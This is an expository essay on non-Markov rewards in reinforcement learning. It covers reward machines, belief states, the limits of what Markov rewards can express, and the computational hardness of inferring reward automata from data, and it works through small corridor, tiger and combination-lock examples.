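# Who supplies the memory when a reward depends on the past: the designer, the environment or the agent

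## Why some rewards need memory, and who can provide it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error from numerical rewards. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. The designer specifies the task through the reward, so an agent that maximises it does what the designer intended only if the reward is right.

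Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that states and rewards are Markov, meaning that given the current state and action, the next state and reward don't depend on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto's textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treats this as a restriction on the state, not on the process. The state has to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. On that reading, if a task breaks the Markov property, its state is missing information that the designer, the environment or the agent has to supply.

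### A task that the present location cannot settle

A robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a coffee machine in cell 1 and a desk in cell 5. It starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right on each step. It picks up a coffee by entering cell 1. Its task is to bring a coffee to the desk. It should earn a reward of 1 when it reaches the desk with coffee, which ends the task, and 0 on every other step.

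A history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to now. In one history, the robot walks 3, 4, 5 and arrives with nothing. In another, it walks 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Both end with the same step from cell 4 into cell 5, but the reward for that step should be 0 in the first history and 1 in the second. A function of the current cell, the action and the next cell gives that step the same value in both histories, so it can't be the right reward. The robot's movement is still Markov. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines its problem this way, with a Markov transition function and a reward function that takes the whole history as its argument.

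The current cell doesn't determine the right action either. In cell 3 the robot should go left before it has coffee and right afterwards. If it sees only its cell and always makes the same move in the same cell, it either never reaches the coffee or never gets past cell 2 on the way back. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that random choice can break such loops. But it is slow. A robot that tosses a fair coin in the three middle cells and turns round at either end takes 28 steps on average to deliver its coffee, while a robot that stores one fact about its past takes 6.

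### The reward machine

That one fact is whether the robot has been to the coffee machine yet. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard way to write such facts down. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads high-level events, moves between memory states and outputs rewards. The corridor task needs two memory states, *u*₀ for "no coffee yet" and *u*₁ for "coffee collected", plus an end state.

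| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₀ | coffee | *u*₁ | 0 |
| *u*₀ | desk, or no event | *u*₀ | 0 |
| *u*₁ | desk | end | 1 |
| *u*₁ | coffee, or no event | *u*₁ | 0 |

The machine receives events rather than cell numbers. A labelling function *L* detects these events in raw experience. Here it maps cell 1 to {coffee}, cell 5 to {desk} and the other cells to the empty set. On the long walk, the six steps produce the labels nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, nothing, desk. The machine stays in *u*₀ for the first step, moves to *u*₁ on the second, stays there for the next three, and outputs 1 on the sixth. On the short walk, the labels are nothing and desk, so the machine never leaves *u*₀ and outputs 0 on both steps.

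A reward machine over a set *P* of event names consists of a finite set *U* of memory states, an initial state *u*₀, a transition function δᵤ that maps a memory state and a set of events to the next memory state, and a function δᵣ that supplies the reward. In the full definition, δᵣ outputs a reward function over environment states and actions, so the agent faces different reward functions at different stages. The table above describes what Toro Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine, in which δᵣ outputs a number. A later version in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) adds terminal states and lets the labelling function read the action and both the old and new environment states, whereas the original read only the state the agent had reached.

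The running example in the 2018 paper is a grid of offices where the robot has the same errand but must not step on the decorations. The machine for this task has four states because it must also record whether the robot has broken a decoration, which rules out any further reward. This kind of memory can therefore track constraints as well as progress.

Pairing the memory state with the location restores the Markov property. The pair (cell, memory state) is an augmented state, that is, the original state together with a memory value that summarises the relevant past. If *p* gives the transition probabilities of the environment, the probabilities for pairs are

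*p*′(⟨*s*′, *u*′⟩ | ⟨*s*, *u*⟩, *a*) = *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) if *u*′ = δᵤ(*u*, *L*(*s*′)), and 0 otherwise.

The location changes as before, and the memory state updates according to the label. The step from cell 4 to cell 5, which had no single correct reward, now earns 0 from (4, *u*₀) and 1 from (4, *u*₁). Cell 3 also splits into two states with different best moves and different values. With γ = 0.9, the reward is two steps away from (3, *u*₁) and worth 0.9, but six steps away from (3, *u*₀) and worth 0.9⁵, about 0.59. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy over these pairs earns the same expected reward in this ordinary Markov problem as in the original task, so standard learning algorithms apply unchanged. The size of the state space is multiplied by the number of memory states. A finite machine also has limits, which the next section covers. The usual example is that it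 cannot keep an open-ended count.

### Partial observability and the belief state

The corridor robot knows where it is, but under partial observability, an agent's current observation does not reveal everything relevant about the environment's state. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building where corridor junctions can look alike. A policy that chooses actions from the latest observation alone has to treat those junctions as the same place.

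Their remedy is the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden environment states given the history. Write *b*(*s*) for the current probability of state *s*, *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, and *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) for the probability of observing *o* on arrival in *s*′. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief is

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) · Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*).

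The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor *O* weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A problem with two hidden states shows the arithmetic. A tiger waits behind one of two closed doors. Opening its door costs 100, opening the other earns 10, and listening costs 1 and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum reduces to the old belief. Start with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. A sound from the left raises it to

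0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second sound from the left raises the belief to 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. If the next sound comes from the right, the belief falls back to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 8.5 − 15 = −6.5 at a belief of 0.85, and about +6.7 at 0.97.

The belief state is a sufficient statistic, which means that once the agent has it, no further detail of the history improves its estimate of the current state, and the process over belief states is Markov again. This agent can store less than the belief state, because the best policy in the long run is to listen until one side has a lead of two sounds, and a small counter can track that lead. If listening accuracy is 0.65 instead of 0.85, the required lead is five. Kaelbling and colleagues add that there is no known bound, based on the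 size of the problem, on how large the best controller of this kind may have to be.

If the memory state is hidden, the coffee task also becomes a partially observable process, because the robot sees only its cell while the true state is the pair (cell, memory state). Since the coffee machine always works and the robot always starts without coffee, a robot that knows the rules can track the memory state with certainty. If the machine were unreliable, the robot would need to keep a probability for each memory state, as in the tiger problem.

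### Task memory and agent memory

Task memory, which the reward needs to score behaviour correctly, is distinct from agent memory, which the policy uses to choose actions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts the computation of rewards outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the same robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Anything stored to compute the reward is therefore also outside the agent, which may or may not have access to it.

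Suppose the scorer uses the two-state machine but the robot sees only its current cell. The scorer computes every reward correctly, but the robot can't earn any reward by following a fixed assignment of moves to cells.

It is just as common for the agent to need memory when the reward does not. In the tiger problem, the reward depends on the door the agent opens and where the tiger is now, so the scorer needs no history, but the agent has to count sounds. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives a neater example. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of two others, the agent sees only the room it is in, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. A reward machine with one state produces exactly these rewards but gives the agent no memory to help it find the cookie. A machine with four states produces the same rewards and also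 records whether there is a cookie and, once the agent has looked, which room the cookie is in. Adding that machine's state to the observation makes the problem Markov. A machine that reproduces the rewards correctly may therefore still lack the memory the agent needs to make good decisions.

A scorer with too little memory is probably the more worrying failure for anyone who wants an AI system to do an intended task. Suppose the scorer in the corridor has no memory and gives 1 for any arrival at the desk. The best policy is then to walk straight there in two steps, without coffee. Giving the robot perfect recall would not fix this, because the reward would still not depend on whether it had fetched the coffee.

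### Who supplies the memory

A designer can write the reward machine. As Toro Icarte and colleagues remark, someone has to program the reward anyway, because artificial agents do not perceive reward by nature. The designer must know which past events matter and how they combine, and must have detectors for them. Redesigning the machine cannot correct some detector faults. Suppose the corridor's labelling function misses the coffee machine. The successful walk 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the fruitless walk 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5 then produce identical labels, five blanks and a desk, so every machine that takes those labels as input gives both walks the same reward. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) constructs a similar case in a ten-state office, where no reward machine can encode the actual reward if the labelling function is wrong.

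Designers also supply agent memory, often without calling it that. *Agent-State Construction with Auxiliary Inputs* (Tao, White and Machado, 2022) collects examples of inputs that engineers have added by hand, such as a curling robot's errors on earlier throws. The simplest example is frame stacking, common in work on Atari games, which gives the agent its last four observations at once. In the corridor, four observations are just enough if the robot walks straight to the desk, because cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 are still in its window just before it arrives. If it goes back and forth between cells 3 and 4 on the way, the coffee machine drops out of the window and the reward is ambiguous again. To choose the window's length, the designer has to know how many steps back the reward can depend on.

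Sometimes the environment keeps the record. If the robot has a tray with a sensor on it, the observation becomes the cell plus "cup" or "no cup", and the reward is Markov in that observation without any machine. Someone must still know that the relevant event leaves a trace that lasts until the reward is due, and make sure the sensors detect it. A cup on the tray is good evidence that the robot visited the coffee machine, but it doesn't show whether the robot knocked something over on the way.

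Finally, the agent can supply the memory by inferring a summary of its own history. Tao and colleagues call this summary the agent state and write it as a recursion, *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁), so the new summary depends on the old one, the latest action and the latest observation. The belief update has this form, but the agent needs a correct model of the environment to compute *f*. A recurrent neural network learns the parameters of *f* through training, so the agent doesn't need that model. It still needs a network with enough capacity and a training signal that responds to the relevant differences between histories.

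An agent can also try to infer an explicit reward machine, though this usually still leaves much of the work to the designer. The method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, for example, requires the designer to supply a finite set of event detectors in advance. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) goes further and treats both the machine and the labelling function as unknown.

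### A memory that exists and a memory that a learner finds

In one sense a suitable memory always exists, because any reward that depends on the past becomes Markov when the state is the entire history. But such a state never recurs within an episode, so what the agent learns in one state is of no direct use in the next. Results about added memory are therefore interesting when the memory is small. A proof that a two-state machine makes the coffee task expressible (that is, some reward of the permitted kind ranks behaviour as intended) doesn't show how anyone would find that machine. Whether a memory is learnable depends on the particular learner and on the amount and kind of data it has.

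The corridor shows that a task can need little memory even when its reward is hard to find by exploring. Suppose a robot chooses each move by tossing a coin, in episodes of six steps. Only one sequence of moves delivers the coffee in time, so the robot sees a reward once in 64 episodes on average. If every distance is three times as long and each episode has 18 steps, it sees a reward once in 262,144 episodes on average. The machine that solves the task has two memory states in both corridors. Until the robot first succeeds, all its data fit a one-state machine that always outputs 0.

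A successful walk doesn't identify the reward rule either. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that several reward machines can encode the same reward function, since they need to agree only on label sequences that the environment can produce. The differences between these machines don't matter unless the environment changes. But limited data can also fit rules that give the wrong reward in the current environment. The successful walk 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 fits the correct rule, "reward at the desk after visiting cell 1", but also fits "reward at the desk after visiting cell 2 twice" and "reward at the desk on the sixth step". The walk 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5 earns 0, which eliminates both wrong rules. Until a robot takes that walk, or another that separates the rules, its data gives it no reason to favour the right one.

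## What added memory makes expressible, and what it leaves out

The coffee task needed one extra fact in the state before a Markov reward could score it. To judge how far adding to the state can help, we first need examples of tasks that no Markov reward can express with the state unchanged. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study such tasks in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* through a thought experiment. A designer, Alice, translates a task she has in mind into a reward function, and a learning agent, Bob, maximises expected discounted reward. They ask whether Alice can always find a reward function that conveys her task.

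The environment has finitely many states and actions. The designer knows all of them, along with the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the agent's starting state. Her only restriction is that the reward must be Markov.

Abel and colleagues allow three kinds of task. In the first, Alice picks a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses that task if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest value from the start state and every other deterministic policy has a lower value. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. In the second kind, Alice gives a partial ordering of policies, marking some as excellent, some as good and some as bad, and leaving the rest unranked. In the third, she orders trajectories of a fixed length, for instance to prefer those that reach a goal safely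 within a time limit.

They prove (Theorem 4.1) that for each kind of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is a pair of coordinates. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that should circle an obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its coordinates don't record that.

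### A two-state task worked through

The smallest counterexample has two states, *s*₀ and *s*₁, and two actions, 1 and 2. Bob starts in *s*₀, and both actions move him to the other state, so he alternates between the two forever. His task is to use each action in exactly one state. The policy π₁₂ takes action 1 in *s*₀ and action 2 in *s*₁, and the other policies are named the same way. The acceptable policies are π₁₂ and π₂₁, and the unacceptable policies are π₁₁ and π₂₂.

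Abel and colleagues argue in words that no Markov reward favours only the acceptable pair. The algebra below, and the repair that follows it, are a worked derivation and not theirs. Let *r*₀(*i*) be the reward for action *i* in *s*₀ and *r*₁(*j*) the reward for action *j* in *s*₁. Bob is in *s*₀ at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in *s*₁ at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the value of π*ᵢⱼ* is

*Vᵢⱼ* = (*r*₀(*i*) + γ *r*₁(*j*)) / (1 − γ²).

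One term depends only on *i* and the other only on *j*. Adding the values in pairs therefore gives

*V*₁₂ + *V*₂₁ = *V*₁₁ + *V*₂₂,

because each side contains all four rewards exactly once. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger. So even the looser version of the task is out of reach. If Alice makes the acceptable pair tie for the highest value, the other two policies tie with them.

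Alice now stores one bit, the action Bob took in *s*₀, and overwrites it each time he returns there. She gives him a reward of 1 when his action in *s*₁ differs from the stored one, and 0 otherwise. This reward is Markov in the augmented state, which has three possible values: *s*₀, *s*₁ with action 1 stored, and *s*₁ with action 2 stored. Under π₁₂ or π₂₁, Bob receives 1 at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so at γ = 0.9 his discounted return is 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. Under π₁₁ or π₂₂, his return is 0.

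Only the scorer needs the bit, because Bob can follow π₁₂ from his current state alone. Bob needs it too if a fault replaces his action in *s*₀ with the result of a fair coin toss and the scorer stores the action that actually happened. A rule that ignores the bit then picks the action in *s*₁ that differs from the stored one half the time, while a rule that reads the bit can pick it every time.

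| Bob's rule | Value if he chooses the action in *s*₀ | Value if a coin chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ or π₂₂ | 0 | 2.37 |
| π₁₂ or π₂₁ | 4.74 | 2.37 |
| In *s*₁, take the opposite of the stored action | 4.74 | 4.74 |

The bit also gives Bob new ways to behave. Suppose that, without any fault, he chooses at random in *s*₀ and then takes the opposite action in *s*₁. He earns the full 4.74, but over time he uses both actions in both states. Alice defined her task over four policies, and her new reward ranks those correctly, but she now has to decide whether this fifth way of behaving is also acceptable. If it isn't, she can store the first action permanently and penalise Bob whenever he departs from it in *s*₀. Abel and colleagues touch on this difficulty when they explain that they keep the state space fixed because it's unclear whether it must change if the reward may depend on history.

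### What Alice must know to design the reward

For a given environment and task, Abel and colleagues can determine whether a suitable Markov reward exists, and construct one if it does. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy does so. Because this value is linear in the rewards, "this policy beats that one" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. They use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such inequalities, which either finds rewards that satisfy all of them or establishes that none exist.

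Alice only has to compare the acceptable policies with the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This works because any policy can be made optimal by changing one state's action at a time without ever losing value. If every acceptable policy is better than every fringe policy, a sequence of such changes that starts from an acceptable policy can't leave the acceptable set, so the optimum lies inside it. A sequence that starts from an unacceptable policy has to pass through the fringe to reach the optimum, so the starting policy is no better than some fringe policy and therefore worse than every acceptable one.

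This reasoning also explains why the two-state task is inexpressible. π₁₂ and π₂₁ differ in both states, so every path between them that changes the action in one state at a time passes through π₁₁ or π₂₂. The argument doesn't depend on where the actions lead, and Abel and colleagues find that the task remains inexpressible even if Alice can choose the transition probabilities or the discount factor.

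The procedure runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, which includes the policies Alice lists. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies. With 20 states it has about 3.5 billion, far too many to write out in a detailed ordering.

To see how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues ran the procedure on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the size of the set and how much its policies differed. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose. The results show that the failures aren't confined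 to a few contrived cases, but they don't estimate how often a real task fails, because random sets aren't the tasks that designers want.

In a second experiment, a standard learning algorithm trained a robot on a small grid with a fire. The robot slipped sideways with probability 0.35, and the only acceptable policies were two very cautious ones. With the designed reward, the algorithm soon found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. Alice had to know the acceptable policies before she could design her reward, so the experiment is not evidence that designing a reward this way could have helped anyone discover them.

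Alice also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. Their conclusion lists assumptions that later work should relax, including the assumption that Alice knows how Bob represents state. Not knowing this is a serious problem for a designer who plans to add memory, because if Bob's own state lacks the bit in the coin-toss version, he earns only half of the reward he could.

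### How much a larger state can repair

One could conclude that these limits come only from holding the state space fixed. The circling robot needs to remember its last direction, the two-state task needs one bit, and if a small memory doesn't suffice, the designer can use the entire history as the state. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give this view its best support. They drop the fixed state space and begin with preferences over histories or, where chance is involved, over probability distributions of histories. If the preferences satisfy four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced for rational choice, there is a utility *u*(*h*) for each history *h* such that the preferred distribution is always the one with the higher expected utility. The reward for a new step *t* after history *h* can then simply be the change in utility,

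*r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h* followed by *t*) − *u*(*h*).

Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to the utility of the final history minus a constant. So any preferences of this kind can be expressed by a reward that depends on the full history.

A reward that can depend on the whole history may be of little use to a learner. After *n* steps in the two-state task there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of actions, more than a million by step 20, while the state augmented with one bit has only three values. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues add that a bounded agent, or even a bounded outside observer, may be unable to compute such a reward, because doing so generally requires complete memory.

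A finite memory avoids the explosion but can't handle every task. Suppose people request coffees and the robot should earn its reward when it has delivered exactly as many as they requested. A reward machine with *m* memory states can't score this correctly for every number of requests. Among the *m* + 1 histories that contain 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *m* requests, two must leave the machine in the same state. If the robot then makes the same deliveries in both, the machine outputs the same rewards, even when those deliveries complete the order in only one. If the office never has more than ten outstanding requests, eleven memory states are enough.

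When a task needs only finite memory, an algorithm can build the larger state. *Rewarding Behaviors* gives one that takes a decision process whose history-dependent rewards are written in a suitable formal language and constructs an equivalent Markov decision process. But as *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) points out, designers do these conversions offline, with complete knowledge of the model and the reward, so they don't help an agent that begins with a fixed set of state variables.

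Even a reward that depends on the entire past cannot express some preferences. Abel and colleagues give an example in which Alice accepts one policy and rejects another, though the two differ only in what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so a reward based on those histories can't distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that a preference between policies reflects a preference between the histories they produce. I think this is a reasonable way to define a goal in most settings, but it is an extra assumption that adding memory doesn't guarantee.

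The four axioms are conditions of the same sort. Completeness requires that for every pair of distributions, either one is better or the two are equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles in the ranking. Independence requires that if *A* is better than *B*, a coin toss between *A* and any third option *C* is better than the same toss between *B* and *C*. Continuity requires that if *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.

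To obtain a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It amounts to the equation

*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) *u*(*h*),

where the discount γ(*t*) may vary from step to step but can't be negative. A first step can therefore add a constant to the utilities of everything that may follow, and shrink the differences between them, but it can't reverse their order. The two-state task requires just such a reversal: after action 1 it is better to continue with action 2, and after action 2 it is better to continue with action 1. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to this axiom, and report that Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, resolved it by constructing a richer state.

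Once the state contains enough of the history, the fifth axiom is no longer an obstacle, because the change-in-utility reward above is Markov in the full history. But the first four axioms constrain the preferences themselves, and no amount of added memory can make a preference satisfy independence if it violates it over complete histories. The claim that only the fixed state space limits Markov rewards is therefore true only of the fifth axiom.

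Completeness requires that any two outcomes be comparable, which excludes some goals people might hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives happiness and justice as values that some philosophers consider incomparable. A reward function puts both on one scale, and a longer memory doesn't change that.

### Risk, several objectives and possibilities

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine three classes of task that Markov rewards mostly fail to express. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just make the right one optimal, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the optimum and the ranking of imperfect policies therefore matters. If a reward only had to make a single deterministic policy over the existing states optimal, some Markov reward would always do so. They also hold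 the states fixed and don't sort their tasks by whether memory would help. The four axioms suggest a way to sort them, since memory can help if the goal gives each history a score and ranks policies by their average score.

Risk aversion often makes the best choice depend on how much reward has already been earned. Skalse and Abate compare a certain reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. Suppose an agent values a total reward at its square root, so that each further unit matters less. If the agent has earned nothing so far, the certain 5 is worth √5, about 2.24, and the gamble is worth ½√11, about 1.66. If it has already earned 20, the certain option is worth √25 = 5 and the gamble ½(√31 + √20), about 5.02, so the agent should now gamble, although the options are the same.

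Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward over the original states can reproduce such a transformation. More exactly, if γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. Adding the return so far to the state removes the obstacle. Let *y*ₜ be the discounted reward collected before step *t*, and let *f* be the function that Alice applies to the total. Pay

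γ⁻ᵗ (*f*(*y*ₜ₊₁) − *f*(*y*ₜ))

at step *t*. Discounting cancels the factor γ⁻ᵗ, the differences telescope, and the return equals *f* of the total minus the constant *f*(0). The state must now include *y*ₜ and the time, and *y*ₜ can take ever more values as an episode continues, so a finite machine can generally track it only up to some limit or rounding. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops methods for states augmented with a running quantity of this kind, called the stock, and notes that earlier work on them mainly concerned measures of risk.

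A penalty on variance is harder to express as a reward, because added memory can reproduce the best policy but not the full ranking. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance gives Bob a reward of 0 or 1, and he then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If Alice scores the total by its mean minus a large enough multiple of its variance, Bob's best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure of Markov rewards here to the fifth axiom and say that a larger state overcomes it. A larger state does make the best policy expressible, but the full ranking still violates independence. With a penalty of four times the variance, a certain total of 1 scores 1 and a certain total of 0 scores 0. Suppose a coin toss now replaces the total with 0 on tails in both cases. The first option becomes an even chance of 1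 or 0 and scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, while the second still scores 0. The order has reversed, so no reward can reproduce this ranking, even with perfect memory.

The independence axiom excludes goals like the variance penalty, which depend on the whole distribution of outcomes in a way that no average of scores can match. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan write that independence rejects risk-sensitive objectives, which is too broad because the square-root goal is averse to risk and satisfies the axiom.

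Added memory makes some tasks with several objectives expressible, but not others. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace several rewards only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. One of their examples of a goal that doesn't qualify is maximising the lowest expected total. Suppose one action yields 1 unit of the first reward, another yields 1 unit of the second, and Bob acts once. Either action alone leaves one expected total at 0, while a coin toss between them raises both to 0.5. Even if the scorer has memory, the coin toss's expected score is the average of the two actions' scores, so it can't exceed both. But if Alice cares about the lower total in each run, and Bob acts many times, the scorer can track both totals and reward each increase in the lower one.

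Limits on spending behave similarly. "Never spend more than 3 in any run" requires only a record of spending so far. "Spend no more than 3 on average" compares expectations, and Bowling and colleagues show that constraints of this type can violate both independence and continuity. For example, a plan that earns 1 and spends 3 is better than one that earns 3 and spends 4, because the second breaks the limit. If each is mixed equally with a plan that earns nothing and spends 2, both mixtures respect the limit, with average spending of 2.5 and 3. The second mixture is then better because it earns 1.5 on average rather than 0.5, and this reversal violates independence. Strict priorities violate continuity instead. If safety always comes before speed, no gamble between a fast, safe trip and an accident is exactly as good as a slow, safe trip.

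Skalse and Abate's last class is modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. One example is "Always remain able to return to the start." If a robot walks through the same door in two buildings and never turns back, its history is the same in both. But if the door locks behind it in only one building, it has broken the rule only there. Skalse and Abate prove that in any single, known environment an ordinary Markov reward can express a modal task, for instance by penalising every state from which there is no way back. Apart from trivial cases, no single reward does so in every environment. Here the designer lacks knowledge of the environment's transitions, and a record of the robot's past supplies it only if the robot has tested the door.

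*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, September 2026) offers a vocabulary for such comparisons. It treats a reward function as syntax, or notation, and the preferences over policies that the function induces as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing until one knows which behaviour it ranks above which. The paper informally restates Theorem 4.1 as covering any finite environment. This goes beyond the 2021 result and can't be right as worded, because in an environment with a single state, Alice can express every set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest.

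Abel and Ho also compare eleven ways of writing goals, much as *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) earlier ordered 17 by expressive power. They mark temporal logic (a notation for conditions on sequences of events), constraints and strict priorities as more expressive than Markov reward. With a record of the past, ordinary reinforcement learning can handle a condition on the sequence of events, but a limit on average cost or a strict priority requires a different learning algorithm. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for both.

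## Proofs about how hard the memory is to infer

In a combination lock task, the agent makes 20 choices per attempt, each 0 or 1, and sees the same blank observation throughout. It earns a reward of 1 after the last choice if all 20 match a secret code, and 0 otherwise. A reward machine for this task needs 20 memory states to count the correct choices so far, from 0 to 19, and one more for an attempt that has failed. Anyone who knows the code can write this machine quickly.

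An agent that chooses at random opens the lock once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts on average. If all codes are equally likely, an agent that never repeats a failed code still needs about 524,288 attempts on average, because each failure eliminates exactly one code. A faster computer or a larger network can't reduce this number, since the blank observations and zero rewards contain no other information.

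In a second version, the observation shows how many choices have been correct so far, or that the attempt is over. After a failure, the agent knows which choice was wrong and that all the earlier ones were right, so it knows the right choice for that position too. It fails at most 20 times before succeeding, and 10 times on average. The reward, the machine and the memory's 21 states are the same as before, but the environment now displays the memory, which shrinks the worst case by a factor of about 50,000.

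### Fitting the smallest machine to recorded data

The hidden lock is hard because the data contain almost no information, but E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that informative data can also be hard to use. *Minimum Inferred Finite State Automaton* (2016) states his problem as deciding, for a finite set of data and a number *m*, whether any deterministic finite automaton with at most *m* states agrees with all the data. The paper's version concerns Mealy machines, which attach outputs to transitions, as a simple reward machine does. The problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed machine against the data, but no known algorithm finds a machine in polynomial time for every data set, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

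Zhang's reduction from graph colouring shows where the difficulty comes from. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) review it in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, for automata that accept or reject sequences. Each point in a graph represents a possible first event, and each line a possible second event. For each line between points *i* and *j*, the data record that the automaton accepts "*i*, then the line" and rejects "*j*, then the line". The two points must therefore lead to different memory states, because the same continuation has different results. Points with no line between them may share a state. Choosing memory states is then equivalent to colouring the graph so that no line joins two points of the same colour, and an automaton with *K* + 1 states can fit the data if and only if *K* colours are enough.

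Gold's theorem assumes that the learner can't choose its data, has to find the smallest automaton that fits them, and must succeed on every possible data set. Allowing a somewhat larger automaton doesn't help much. Pitt and Warmuth proved in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial* (1993) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fitting automaton with at most *m*ᶜ states, where *m* is the number of states in the smallest one and *c* is any constant. An automaton that stores every recorded sequence as a branch of a tree always fits, but it gives no information about sequences outside the record.

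A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward after every step, so its data cover every prefix of each run, not just the complete run. Dumitru and colleagues prove that the inference problem remains NP-complete with this extra information, even for a single run with two possible inputs and two possible outputs, and that this also holds for Mealy machines. They also show that approximating the smallest machine is hard for data from several runs, but leave that question open for a single run.

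The problem is easy when the data include every sequence up to a sufficient length. An algorithm that Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin published in 1973 then finds the smallest automaton in time polynomial in the size of the data. For the lock, though, a data set of all sequences of up to 20 choices has 2,097,151 entries.

### Predicting rewards without finding the machine

Gold's theorem doesn't rule out a neural network that predicts rewards without producing an automaton. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant proved a result that covers such learners too. The learner receives random labelled examples from an unknown distribution. It may represent its hypothesis in any form that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, and it only has to predict slightly better than chance. They show that a polynomial-time learner that did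 this for all automata up to a certain polynomial size could be used to break RSA encryption, recognise quadratic residues and factor a class of large numbers called Blum integers. This holds even if the automata have no loops and accept only sequences of one fixed length.

The proof treats an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography anyone can encrypt, so she can encrypt her own messages and collect as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. Each pair is an example of the decryption function. That function has a short description, which includes the secret key, and Kearns and Valiant simplify its computation until a small automaton can perform it. If the eavesdropper could learn the automaton from examples, she could read other people's messages.

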